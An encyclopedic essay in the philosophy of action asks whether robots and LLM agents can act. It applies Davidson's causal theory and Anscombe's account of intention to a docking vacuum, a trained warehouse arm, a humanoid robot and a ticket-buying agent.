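# Can robots act? Intention-based and graded accounts of artificial agency

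## What is asked when we ask whether a robot acts

Whether robots can act is a question in the philosophy of action. In this field, an action is something a system does, as opposed to something that merely happens in it or to it, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers developed most of their theories of action with adult humans in mind, but engineers now build machines that clean floors, move boxes, write software and buy tickets, and they call many of these machines agents. People disagree about whether any of what these machines bring about counts as action, and about what a machine would need for it to count, though few dispute what the machines can bring about.

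The underlying contrast is an everyday one. A woman raises her arm to greet a friend, and later a nurse lifts the same arm. The arm may follow the same path both times, but the woman does something with it only when she greets her friend. Hong Yu Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, adds harder pairs. A person's hand can rise because she is waving or because a magnetic pulse has stimulated her brain. Her leg can kick, or it can jerk when a doctor taps her knee. The knee jerk comes from her own nervous system, so a cause inside the body is not enough to make a movement an action. Wong finds the same contrast in thought, between reasoning one's way to a solution and having it turn up while the mind wanders.

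We can distinguish what a robot does from what merely happens to it without yet showing that it acts. When a robot arm in a warehouse lifts a box onto a conveyor belt, it is natural to say that the arm moved the box. When a forklift clips the arm and it swings aside, it is natural to say that the swing happened to it. But a door with a spring closer also shuts by itself on some days and because of a gust on others, and nobody takes the door for an agent. We use verbs of doing for many things, and Wong's examples, given on behalf of the sceptic, include volcanoes that destroy villages and detergent that cleans stains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that agency in the loosest sense is virtually everywhere, because any two things that affect each other can count as acting on each other. Wong is similarly cautious about his own machine example. An output that a system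 has learned to produce differs from one caused by a glitch in the circuit, but the learned output might still not be active in any substantial sense.

### Which movements, and which machines

Wong separates two questions that writers on action seldom distinguish. The first, which he calls the problem of action, is which of a system's movements and outputs are things it does and which only happen to it. The second, the problem of agenthood, is whether the system can act at all.

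Healthy adults are clearly agents, so philosophers have gone straight to the problem of action and argued about borderline behaviour such as idle fidgeting or expressions of emotion. With an infant, a spider or a robot, they cannot skip the problem of agenthood. If the warehouse arm is not an agent, comparing the lift with the swing will not reveal an action, because the lift is just something that happens in the arm, like the warming of its motors. For machines, Wong therefore addresses agenthood first.

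The priority is weaker than it sounds. Wong grants that nobody can judge whether a system is able to act without at least a rough idea of which parts of its core repertoire might count as actions, so in practice the two inquiries have to be pursued together. His ordering still rules out concluding that a machine is an agent just because its most purposeful-looking movement is so unlike a collision.

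The standard textbook on artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents, a premise that Wong describes as entirely undefended. He also notes that researchers who are wary of claiming that their systems understand anything will readily say that the systems act. He guesses that this is because John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment against the idea that running a program amounts to understanding, made researchers careful about claims of understanding, while no equally famous argument did the same for action.

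A definition that fixes how a profession uses a word cannot show that everything it covers acts in the way the woman does when she greets her friend. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium that IVADO, an AI research consortium, held in May 2026. There the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that computer scientists typically use "AI agent" to mean a system that performs goal-directed tasks with external tools, reasoning processes and up-to-date information, while philosophers also expect an agent to pursue ends of its own. A program can therefore be an agent in the computer scientists' sense but not in the philosophers', without either group being mistaken. Two other speakers, who both approach technical systems from philosophy, disagreed about what agency requires. Dominic Martin asked only for representations of the world, motivational states such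 as goals, and the capacity to act on the environment in light of both. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that present language models are agents in any meaningful sense, because in her view they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Engineers' use of the word "agent" could not have settled this disagreement. The technical usage may also carry assumptions of its own. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest the idea that agency is purely a property of an individual, which they trace through decades of AI research.

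### Four machines

In practice, the word "robot" covers a very mixed collection of systems. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) sorts artificial systems by where their behaviour comes from. Engineers write the rules that a designed, or top-down, system follows. For a learned, or bottom-up, system, they supply a learning algorithm and an environment, and the rules form during training. Hybrid systems combine learning with a structure that engineers design. Four example machines span this range, two of them invented for the purpose and two close to existing products.

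A simple vacuum robot can be programmed to return to its dock when its battery runs low. The program compares the battery's voltage with a fixed number. When the voltage falls below that number, the program stops the brushes and turns the robot until a sensor picks up the dock's infrared signal. It then steers the robot to keep the signal centred, and cuts the motors when current flows through the charging contacts. A programmer wrote every step, and nothing in the program changes with experience. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) discuss a less rigid vacuum robot, which learns a map of the room by wandering about and switches itself on when dust builds up. They see little reason to refuse it "some title to being an agent". They are less inclined to say this of a motion-sensitive light switch, which has a fixed response to a fixed stimulus. The docking vacuum lies somewhere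 between the two.

**The warehouse arm.** Suppose engineers trained the arm that moved the box by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward signals which outputs lead to more reward. A neural network takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands, which are close to random at first. The engineers chose to reward the system whenever a box lands on the belt. Each time this happens, the training program adjusts the network so that the commands that led to the reward become more probable in similar situations. Closing the gripper isn't itself rewarded, but it precedes the reward on successful attempts, so it too becomes more frequent. After many thousands of attempts, the arm handles boxes in positions that no engineer listed, using movements that no engineer wrote. Much training of this kind takes place in simulators, where failed attempts damage nothing,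 although Chai and Railton note that transferring a skill from the simulator to the physical world is still a serious difficulty.

**The humanoid.** Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can run a humanoid robot called Apollo 2. As Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the system, it divides the work between two models. A planning model takes the user's instruction, breaks it into steps and tracks progress until the task is done. A vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and words into motor control, carries out the movements. Asked to put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and sets the can down in its place. The planner cannot move a finger by itself: its only output, according to the model card from Google DeepMind (2026), is text.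 (A successor followed in November, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as the company's most capable model of the type.)

The best documented case of a robot that puts its plan into words is an earlier version. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report, describes a vision-language-action model that first turns a broad task, such as sorting clothes, into short written steps, such as moving the gripper left so that it is closer to the clothes. It then maps each step to motor commands. With the written stage switched on, the robot got measurably further through tasks with several steps. This is the developer's own test, but it suggests that the sentences are more than a commentary for onlookers, since switching off a mere commentary should not have affected the robot's performance. The result does not show that the sentences express beliefs or intentions. Parada describes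 the newer planner as observing, reasoning and understanding, but whether those verbs fit is part of the dispute, and one can describe the mechanism without them.

**The ticket buyer.** An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that its outputs change things outside the conversation. The model itself computes which piece of text is likely to come next, and builds sentences by repeating this step. An ordinary program gives the model a text containing the user's request and a list of available tools, such as a web search or a payment service. If the model outputs a tool command, the program executes it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. In Chai and Railton's example, a user asks only for a cinema ticket on a given evening, and the agent might look up showings and reviews, compare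 them with what the user has liked before, and pay. Without the loop, the same model could describe how to buy a ticket but could not buy one. Coding tools such as Claude Code work in a similar way.

Longin wrote before machines like the humanoid and the ticket buyer existed, and they fit his hybrid class only loosely. Their models are learned, but engineers designed the division into planner and controller, or the loop and its list of tools. In all four machines, someone else sets the goal, through a line of code, a reward, a spoken instruction or a typed request. The machines differ in how much is left undecided between the goal and the movement. Almost nothing is left undecided for the vacuum, while the ticket buyer's user may not know which sites the program will visit.

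### Looking inside and watching from outside

Wong distinguishes two ways of finding out whether any of the four is an agent. In the architectural approach, one starts from systems whose agency seems beyond doubt, works out what internal organisation gives them the capacity to act, and then looks for the same organisation, or something that does the same job, in the doubtful case. Theorists who take this approach disagree widely about what to look for. Some look for a faculty of reason, others for central control over the whole body as opposed to local reflexes, and others for the self-maintaining organisation of a living thing.

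The behavioural approach studies a system much as a field biologist studies an unknown species. The observer watches the system, perhaps interferes with it, and asks whether it behaves as if it were acting, or whether anyone could make sense of its behaviour without crediting it with beliefs and goals. Alan Turing's test for thinking machines, which a program passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's, takes this approach.

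Fieldwork can reveal differences that a spectator would miss. As long as every box arrives in the same spot, the trained warehouse arm looks no different from an arm that merely replays a recorded movement. If the box is shifted by a hand's breadth, the second arm misses it. The weakness of the approach is that people see agency far too readily. Wong cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers attributed agency even to flat geometric figures moving on a screen. People will attribute it much more readily to a robot with a face and a fluent voice.

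The architectural approach errs in the other direction. It is modelled on human beings and other animals, and Wong charges it with chauvinism because a machine might achieve through a different organisation what a central nervous system achieves in a mammal, and nobody has shown that it could not. Turing's test shares some of this fault, since it uses resemblance to one known kind of agent as the standard for all agents.

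Wong concludes that a verdict on a machine needs evidence about both its behaviour and its inner workings. His main reason is that we would withdraw an attribution based on behaviour if we discovered that nothing inside the system could support it. Suppose that the humanoid tidies a room flawlessly, but we then learn that a person next door was controlling its movements with a headset and hand controls. No one would go on crediting the robot with the tidying, even though its behaviour was the same. So something about the inside matters, though the example does not show what. A defender of the behavioural approach could reply that longer observation would reveal the operator, for instance when she went home for the night.

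### Narrow, broad and graded accounts

Accounts of what agency requires fall into three groups. On a narrow account, only a being that can act intentionally, for reasons, is an agent. Philosophers associate this view with G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as the standard conception of action. On a broad account, anything that interacts with its environment in a goal-related way is an agent. On a graded account, agency comes in degrees, or in several kinds, between these two.

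The distinction between narrow and broad accounts differs from Wong's distinction between looking inside a system and only observing its behaviour. Some of the broadest accounts, which extend agency to single cells, are entirely architectural, since they locate agency in how a living thing is organised.

The families disagree about the four machines. On most readings of the narrow account, none of them acts, while on the broad account, as Longin applies it, all of them are agents. On these readings, neither account distinguishes the vacuum from the humanoid with its written plan, and Longin's case for a graded account starts from this failure to tell such systems apart. Graded accounts differ in form. Longin proposes a scale with distinct steps, while Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, and Chai and Railton describe each system by a profile of separate capacities, so the warehouse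 arm could surpass the ticket buyer in one capacity and fall short of it in another.

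## Davidson: actions are caused by beliefs and desires

Donald Davidson gave the narrow account its most influential form, and whether it excludes all four machines depends on the details of his version. He developed it mainly in three essays, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), "Agency" (1971) and "Intending" (1978). Davidson (2001) reprints all three in *Essays on Actions and Events* and explains in the introduction where he had changed his mind.

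### Reasons as causes

A man comes home and flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. In Davidson's terms, this explanation rationalises the action by showing something the man saw in doing it. It refers to two mental states. One is a pro-attitude, a deliberately broad term that covers desires, urges, moral views, tastes and economic prejudices. It even covers a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint in someone who never thinks it worth doing. The other is a belief that connects the action to the attitude, in this case that flipping the switch will turn on the light. Davidson calls the pair the primary reason for the action.

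More exactly, R is the primary reason why someone did A, under a description d, only if R combines a pro-attitude towards actions that have a certain property with the belief that A, under d, has that property. The attitude is general, since any of indefinitely many movements would satisfy the man's wish for light. The belief connects that wish with this particular flip of the switch. The definition mentions descriptions because one action can have several. When the man flipped the switch, he also alerted a prowler without knowing it. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same event, but his wish for light is a reason for it only under the first description.

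The attitude and the belief supply the premises of a practical syllogism, a form of argument that goes back to Aristotle. In "Intending", Davidson imagines a cook who adds sage to a stew. "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew" expresses the cook's attitude, and "adding sage will improve its taste" expresses his belief. Together they imply that adding sage is desirable. The cook need not actually reason this way, as long as his attitudes could have supplied the premises. The syllogism shows only that, from his point of view, there was some reason to add sage. It cannot represent how he weighs competing reasons. If sage also gives a guest a rash, an equally valid syllogism shows that adding it is undesirable. Davidson soon gave up the idea that an agent's reasons deductively entail a verdict on the action.

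Davidson also makes the more contested claim that the primary reason for an action causes it, as well as making sense of it. He argues that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, yet do it for a different reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus has some, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire, paired with the relevant belief, would make sense of the trip. On Davidson's view, the haircut pair explains it because only that pair caused Larry to go. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely had, a problem now called Davidson's challenge. Some appeal to counterfactuals, such as that Larry would still have gone if he hadn't wanted soda but would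 have stayed at home if he hadn't wanted a haircut. They deny that causal relations between mental states and movements make these counterfactuals true.

In 1963, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that causal explanation was the wrong kind of explanation for actions. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that wanting to signal a turn is not logically distinct from signaling intentionally, since nobody signals intentionally without wanting to. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causation holds between the events themselves. For example, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still separate events. Other critics objected that causes require laws, and that nobody knows a law connecting wishes with deeds. Davidson answered that we can know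 that one event caused another without knowing the law that covers them. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law that covers them will describe them in quite different terms, not by the pages they were reported on. Similarly, the law that covers a reason and an action may be stated only in terms of neurons.

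Melden's deeper worry was that if actions had causes, the agent would be a helpless victim of what goes on inside him. Davidson thought that this would follow only if every cause needed an agent behind it, and many causes have none. On his theory human actions are caused too, so we cannot deny that a robot acts merely because everything inside it is cause and effect.

### One event under several descriptions

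People also do things by accident. In "Agency", Davidson considers three ways of spilling coffee. I may spill it on purpose, I may empty the cup on purpose thinking it contains tea, or you may jog my hand. The spill is my action in the first two cases, because I intentionally empty the cup, but not in the third. Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under at least one description. A naval officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck* believing she is the *Tirpitz* does not sink the *Bismarck* intentionally, but sinking her is still his action. If a wave throws him against the firing button and the ship sinks, he is not the agent.

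One action can therefore have many descriptions. Suppose a queen kills the king by emptying a vial of poison into his ear, which she does by moving her hand. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, so the killing cannot be a further action. Davidson borrows Joel Feinberg's comparison with an accordion, since we can stretch the description to include more effects while the event remains the same. He concludes that all actions are bodily movements, in a sense broad enough to include standing still and doing sums in one's head.

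Suppose the docking vacuum knocks over a vase and breaks it on its way to the dock. We would say that the vacuum broke the vase, but we also say that a ball broke a window, which Davidson reads as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. On his account, the vacuum breaks the vase as an agent only if it was doing something intentionally at the time. If it never does anything intentionally, it cannot do anything unintentionally either, so it cannot have an accident in the way that I have one with the coffee.

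"Intending" adds another state to the theory. In 1963 Davidson had thought that when we mention the intention with which someone acts, we are only redescribing the action in terms of her reasons. But a person may intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it or started work, and she may never build it. There is then no action to redescribe, so her intention must be a state in its own right. That state probably persists once she starts building. Someone writing the first letter of the word "action" has much the same attitude to the rest of the word as she had a moment before. Davidson came to regard intending as the basic notion, and he gave up reducing it to beliefs and desires. Michael Bratman made a similar point about what intentions are for. I may want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them, but I won't set off until I have settled on going. AI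 researchers later turned Bratman's version into software.

### The climber and the gripper

A primary reason can cause the movement it is a reason for without making that movement an action. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His belief and desire caused the loosening and would have made sense of it, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur outside the body. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. It is doubtful that he killed his enemy intentionally, although he fired intentionally. Davidson therefore required beliefs and desires to cause an action "in the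 right way", and he despaired of saying what that way was.

An engineer could reproduce the climber's case in a robot arm that holds a heavy load over an edge with an electromagnetic gripper. The arm's memory contains the goal of reducing strain on the wrist joint and a model of the arm that predicts that opening the gripper will reduce this strain. When the goal becomes active, the planning routine begins a demanding computation. The processor draws so much current that the supply voltage drops, the magnet weakens and the load falls. The goal and the model together caused the load's release, which serves the goal, but the planner never issued a command to open the gripper.

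It looks as if we could specify the right way here, because engineers can trace the route. It should run from the goal and the model to a selected command, and from the command through the motor controller to the gripper. Several repairs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for the human case carry over to the arm:

- **Proximate cause.** Some philosophers require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. This excludes the falling load, since the planner had selected no command. But suppose that the planner does select the command, and that storing it overloads the supply before the controller can receive it. Then the nearest thing the arm has to an intention opens the gripper, and still by a fluke.
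- **Sensitivity.** Others require the movement to vary with information about what needs doing. The climber's hands would have loosened in the same way on a stickier rope. The drop in voltage is just as blind to the state of the load.
- **Guidance.** Harry Frankfurt's requirement is that the mechanism go on guiding the movement while it is under way. A failing magnet corrects nothing.

For cases like that of the wild pigs, the usual proposal is that events must roughly follow the agent's plan.

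The sensitivity and guidance conditions handle the gripper case, but machines can easily satisfy them. The docking vacuum keeps adjusting its course to the infrared signal, so its movement is both sensitive and guided. In a machine, these conditions separate normal working from malfunction, and for designed machines the designer decides which is which. Another engineer might design a gripper to release its load when the voltage drops, and the same physical route would then be normal. But no engineer specified a route through the warehouse arm's trained network.

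Davidson had another reason for pessimism. He wanted the route to be a course of practical reasoning, in which attitudes bring about an action because it makes sense in light of them. He thought that if anyone could spell out that route in full, we would no longer need the word "cause" and would have a law that leads from attitudes to actions. But he also argued that no strict law connects states described as beliefs and desires with physical events. An engineer can write an exact rule that leads from the robot arm's stored entries to its commands, but the rule doesn't settle whether any of those entries is a belief or a desire.

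### A program with the right names

Davidson's theory hardly applies to the docking vacuum. A primary reason for docking would consist of a pro-attitude towards charging and a belief that docking leads to charging. The program has only a voltage check, and no part of it represents docking as a means to anything. If the owner unplugs the dock from the mains but keeps its signal running on a battery, the robot will still drive up to it, even though docking no longer charges it.

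O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee that works in much the same way. Registering nectar triggers the bee's flight directly, with no desire in between, and the bee keeps flying at nectar behind an impassable barrier. O'Brien therefore requires an intentional agent to have desire-like states as well as informational ones. Information that a goal is out of reach can then suppress the desire, and the creature can stop repeating the behavior.

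A belief-desire-intention program, or BDI program, does have separate parts for these jobs. Longin traces the design to Bratman's model of human practical reasoning, and implementations vary a good deal. As an illustration, take a cart that delivers samples in a hospital. Its program keeps a store of "beliefs", such as that the second lift is out of order, and a store of "desires", such as that a certain sample be in the laboratory. It also has a library of plans, each with a note of what the plan achieves and when it is usable. In every cycle the program does the following:

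1. It updates the beliefs from the cart's sensors.
2. It looks for plans that would achieve one of the desires, given the current beliefs.
3. It selects a plan and copies it into a store of "intentions".
4. It carries out the next step of that plan, and keeps the plan until the sample has arrived or a new belief rules the plan out.

In form, this fits Davidson's theory closely. A desire entry specifies a kind of outcome, a belief entry identifies a plan as a way of reaching it, and together they cause the cart to set off. The commitment lasts beyond the moment of choice, as the later theory requires. The program can also meet Davidson's challenge, because if two desires both favour a trip to the laboratory, an engineer can look up which of them triggered the plan.

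But a programmer could rename the stores "table A", "table B" and "table C", and the cart would make exactly the same deliveries. The names reflect how the designers thought about the program, so we need a better reason than the label for calling the entries beliefs. The entries might still be beliefs, since relabelling a diagram of someone's brain would not remove her beliefs.

### What more a belief needs

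Davidson took up this question in two 1990 essays, collected in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004). In "Representation and Interpretation" he considers a computer that plays chess. He argues that a chess player must want to win, or at least understand winning. This requires a general idea of winning, some grasp of what a rule is, and the ability to recognise certain activities as games, as well as knowing what a won position looks like. Ordinary desires also compete with one another and weaken after repeated frustration, so a creature can have one desire only if it has many.

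The same holds for beliefs. We can learn from a computer that an Alitalia flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesday mornings, but the computer doesn't know this, because it has no idea what a flight is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson grants that programmers could in principle add all this. But until a system contains much of the basic information that people have, he will say only that it contains representations of facts and ends, not that it has those beliefs or ends. By this standard, the hospital cart has no belief about the lift, because its entry for the lift is connected with routes through the building and almost nothing else.

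This view, that an attitude exists only within a large network of others, is called holism. It rests on the claim that we tell beliefs apart by their logical connections, so a belief with none of its usual connections would not be the same belief. If someone believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, she should also believe that Tahiti is east of Honolulu. If she seems to deny this, we suspect that we have misunderstood her. Davidson argues that we can attribute beliefs to something only if we find it largely rational by our own standards.

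According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson also argued in 1982 that only human beings have beliefs and desires, because these require linguistic competence. Marcia Cavell explains his reasoning in her introduction to the 2004 collection. A thinker must have the concept of being mistaken by her own standards, and only creatures that communicate with others have that concept. On this view, dogs and babies have no beliefs. Many philosophers reject this conclusion, and some attribute beliefs to animals whenever doing so best explains what they do. Anyone who uses Davidson's test to exclude robots must also exclude most animals.

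### Davidson on thinking machines

In "Turing's Test", Davidson explains why a program that produces fluent English may not meet the condition about language. He simplifies Turing's set-up to one unseen object that answers typed questions. If the answers are grammatical and sensible, the interrogator may conclude that thought is responsible for them, but the thought may be a programmer's. The programmer knew what the words meant, but may have given the object only rules that connect words with other words.

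Davidson objects that Turing's test allows too little outward evidence, whereas other critics often complain that it considers no other kind. He thinks the interrogator needs to watch the object being tested among things that both can perceive, and find out which of its words go with which features of the world.

Even that is not enough, because the object's history matters too. Suppose a person has never met a dog, only creatures that look exactly like dogs, which Davidson calls cogs. When she says "That's a dog" in front of a dog, she means it is a cog, and she is wrong. Programmers might equip a computer to produce the same sentence whenever its sensors detect a dog. If the computer has never had dealings with dogs, Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything.

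Although the narrow account of agency is associated with Davidson, he concludes in "Representation and Interpretation" that there is no reason in principle why an artefact could not believe, desire, intend and act. He asks what we could take away from a person and still have a thinker. Her biological origin does not matter, and she could turn out to be made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice. Size and shape matter only if they get in the way of communication. But a thinker needs a history of contact with the world. If lightning struck a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produced a physical duplicate of Davidson, the duplicate would have no thoughts, because none of its states would trace back to the things they seemed to be about. An artefact that has learned from its dealings with the world does not have that problem. In "Turing's Test", Davidson adds that thoughtfulness is best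 regarded as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

The requirement of a history is open to challenge. Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some concepts involve a causal link between the thinker and the thing thought about, but calls Davidson's reasoning entirely fallacious. The argument is weakest where it moves from some concepts to thinking in general. Perhaps nobody can think about dogs without some causal connection to dogs, but it is much less obvious that thinking about prime numbers requires such a connection. Davidson claims the direct link only for the most basic cases, so his argument also needs the premise that all other thought depends on these. The objection matters less for action, because a system that acts on cinemas and watering cans needs beliefs about ordinary things, whatever else it can think about.

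The other three machines do not all fail for the same reason. Like the chess computer, the warehouse arm has one task and nothing beyond it. The ticket buyer's model connects the word "cinema" with an enormous number of other words, so lack of breadth is no longer the obvious objection. However, its connection with cinemas runs almost entirely through what people have written about them. This resembles the case in which a programmer supplies the meaning, except that no programmer wrote the connections and many of the writers had been to the cinema. Davidson requires only that a thought "somehow" trace back causally to suitable examples, which is too loose to settle whether this indirect connection is enough.

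The humanoid comes closer, because it connects words with camera images and with movements of its own hands. But engineers can copy a trained network into any number of robots, and a new copy has never seen or handled a watering can. In that respect it is like the duplicate in the swamp, though its resemblance to the original is no accident, because its settings come from earlier training. Davidson does not say in either essay whether this inherited history would count.

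### Do a machine's states come from outside?

Longin concludes more firmly that, on Davidson's theory, no existing artificial system acts. His argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. A map is about Munich because people make it and read it that way, whereas a person's belief can be about Munich without anyone interpreting it. Philosophers usually call the first kind derived and the second original, while Longin calls them external and internal. External intentionality is enough for Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, but Longin holds that Davidson requires the internal kind. He argues that the representations in artificial systems come from developers rather than from the systems themselves, and so cannot cause anything in the way that a real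 agent's reasons do.

Longin cites Searle's Chinese Room to support the claim that computers need meaning from outside. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters with those in the book and passes out the characters it prescribes. Readers outside take these for sensible answers, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer also handles symbols only by their form. Some critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Others proposed putting the program into a robot, whose cameras and limbs would connect the symbols with things. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese, and that the camera's signals would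 only give him additional symbols that meant nothing to him.

Davidson agrees with Searle that the purely formal description of a program does not determine what its symbols stand for. But he explicitly denies that this proves anything against a device that runs the program. The device may still have a semantics, which we would have to discover by watching how the device deals with the world. Davidson would therefore want to examine roughly the kind of robot that Searle dismissed. Searle also thought that brains have causal powers that a program cannot supply, whereas Davidson does not think it matters what a thinker is made of. Longin's further claim that intentional states must be emergent properties, located in neither hardware nor software, comes from another philosopher, Thomas Powers. Davidson holds that every mental event is a physical event, which we pick out with different concepts.

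Davidson does not object to mental states merely because they come from outside the agent. In his view, the content of beliefs always depends on outside things, because what a basic belief is about depends on what has caused beliefs of that sort. His 1963 theory counts social conventions among the pro-attitudes and sets no condition on how the agent acquired them. A woman who eats because evolution made her hungry, or goes to church because her parents brought her up to, still acts for a reason. So the fact that an engineer installed a goal does not rule it out as a pro-attitude.

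Longin could make a better case by leaving Searle out and relying on Davidson's "Turing's Test". Davidson says that a machine means nothing if its programmer has made the connection between words and things and has given the machine only connections between words. This applies fairly well to the hospital cart, whose programmers decided which reading goes with "out of order". It is harder to apply to learned systems, which Longin himself describes as developing internal representations of the world to solve a task. To cover them, Longin would have to show that what forms in training is still the developers' meaning, and he does not.

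O'Brien supports him in a different way. If a creature merely carries out the desires that its biology or its designer gave it, she writes, causal processes seem to occur in it rather than originate with it. She therefore requires intentional agents to have some independence of such desires, including the ability to suppress them. The docking vacuum lacks this independence. But her condition applies equally to desires from biology and from design, and it concerns what a system can do with its desires, not who supplied them.

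Not every kind of independence from a designer gives a computer control over what it does. O'Brien imagines a computer that, in a certain informational state, has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20 per cent chance of acting on it. The designer no longer determines what happens, but the computer does not clearly control it either. A person who holds back from something she wants usually does so because of her other desires and beliefs. To give the computer that sort of control, an engineer would have to replace the randomness with more of the network of attitudes that Davidson describes, and he could do so without changing where the original desire came from.

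## Anscombe: the question "Why?" and the agent's own knowledge

Davidson explains an action by the belief and desire that caused it. G. E. M. Anscombe, a student and translator of Wittgenstein, began instead with the questions we ask people about what they are doing. In *Intention* (1957), which appeared six years before Davidson's first essay on action, she asked what we want to know when we ask such questions and what someone must know to answer them. Her approach bears directly on the humanoid, which can put its steps into words, and the ticket buyer, which will explain any purchase on request. The other two machines, the vacuum and the warehouse arm, cannot tell us why they do anything.

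### Asking for a reason

Anscombe calls an action intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. If we ask a woman why she is sawing a plank, and she says that she is making a table, she has given such a reason. Other answers to "Why?" give only a cause. If we ask her why she knocked a cup off the table, she may say that she thought she saw a face at the window and it made her jump. The cause is something in her mind, but she had no reason for knocking the cup off the table.

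An agent can reject the question, most plainly by answering "I was not aware I was doing that". The woman may know that she is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith. In that case she is sawing intentionally, but she is not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. (Davidson's point about descriptions follows Anscombe's.) The woman also rejects the question if she has merely noticed what she is doing, like a pedestrian who sees that she has set off the traffic lights by crossing the road. But someone who says "For no particular reason" accepts the question and answers it. Anscombe compares this to saying "none" when someone asks how much money we have in our pocket.

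A person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without observation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, I have to look at the board to find out what you are writing on it, but not to find out what I am writing. We also know some things besides our actions in this way. A patient can tell with her eyes shut that her knee has jerked, though she did not move it. Practical knowledge is the non-observational knowledge a person has of what she is intentionally doing. Philosophers have found it hard to say what "without observation" means beyond such examples, but they widely agree that the agent does not infer what she is doing from evidence.

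According to Wong, most philosophers of action accept the "Why?" question as the test of intentional action, whether or not they think reasons are causes. An answer must be available to the agent from her own point of view, though she need not have rehearsed it. Wong adds that, on this view, only human beings are genuine agents, because only they have the faculty of reason.

### The man at the pump

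In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house head a murderous government. If asked "Why are you moving your arm up and down?", the man would answer that he is working the pump. He is doing that to fill the cistern, and he is filling the cistern to poison the people inside, in the hope that better rulers will replace them. Moving his arm, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the people are four descriptions of a single action, and each gives the purpose of the one before it. The man's arm also throws a shadow on a rockery as he pumps, and the pump clicks in a regular rhythm. He would not mention the shadow or the clicking in his answers to "Why?", so he is not producing either intentionally.

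In Anscombe's next version of the story, the man knows about the poison but has no part in the plot, and he says he wanted his pay and just did his usual job. If that is true, he is not pumping in order to poison anyone, however guilty he may be. But a plotter cannot acquire this man's intention by telling himself, while he pumps, that he only means to earn his living. Anscombe calls it "obvious bosh" to think that such a speech could settle someone's intention.

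### The list and the record

A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he would be foolish to correct it by changing the word on his list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the record, and changing the word is the right correction.

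An agent's knowledge of her own action resembles the shopper's list. If she thinks she is pressing button A but presses button B, the mistake is in what she does. Anscombe, borrowing from Aquinas, calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". She means at least a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The plotter and the hired man may move their arms in the same way, but the plotter's knowledge of what he is doing makes his pumping an intentional poisoning.

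Davidson holds that the belief and desire are states distinct from the movement and that they cause it. For Anscombe, to call an action intentional is to say that it has a certain form, an order of means and ends, rather than to mention something additional to it. On her view, the agent's understanding of that order is part of the action itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that interpreters disagree over whether practical knowledge is also a cause in the ordinary sense.

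Anscombe's question "Why?" easily handles Davidson's climber, whose hands loosen because the thought of letting go unnerves him. Asked why he let go, he would reject the question, so nobody has to specify how a thought must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional. However, Anscombe does not say what about the climber makes his answer true. We seldom need to ask this about people, because we mostly trust what they say about their own actions, but it is the first thing we would want to know about a machine that produced the same words.

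### Do people always know what they are doing?

Davidson denied that agents always know what they are intentionally doing. Someone who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may not believe that all ten are legible. If they are, he argued, she is making ten legible copies intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that a person can know that she is making ten copies without knowing that she will succeed, just as someone can be crossing a street and never reach the other side. If five copies fail, she can make five more. If she has only one attempt, they say, success would depend too much on luck to be intentional.

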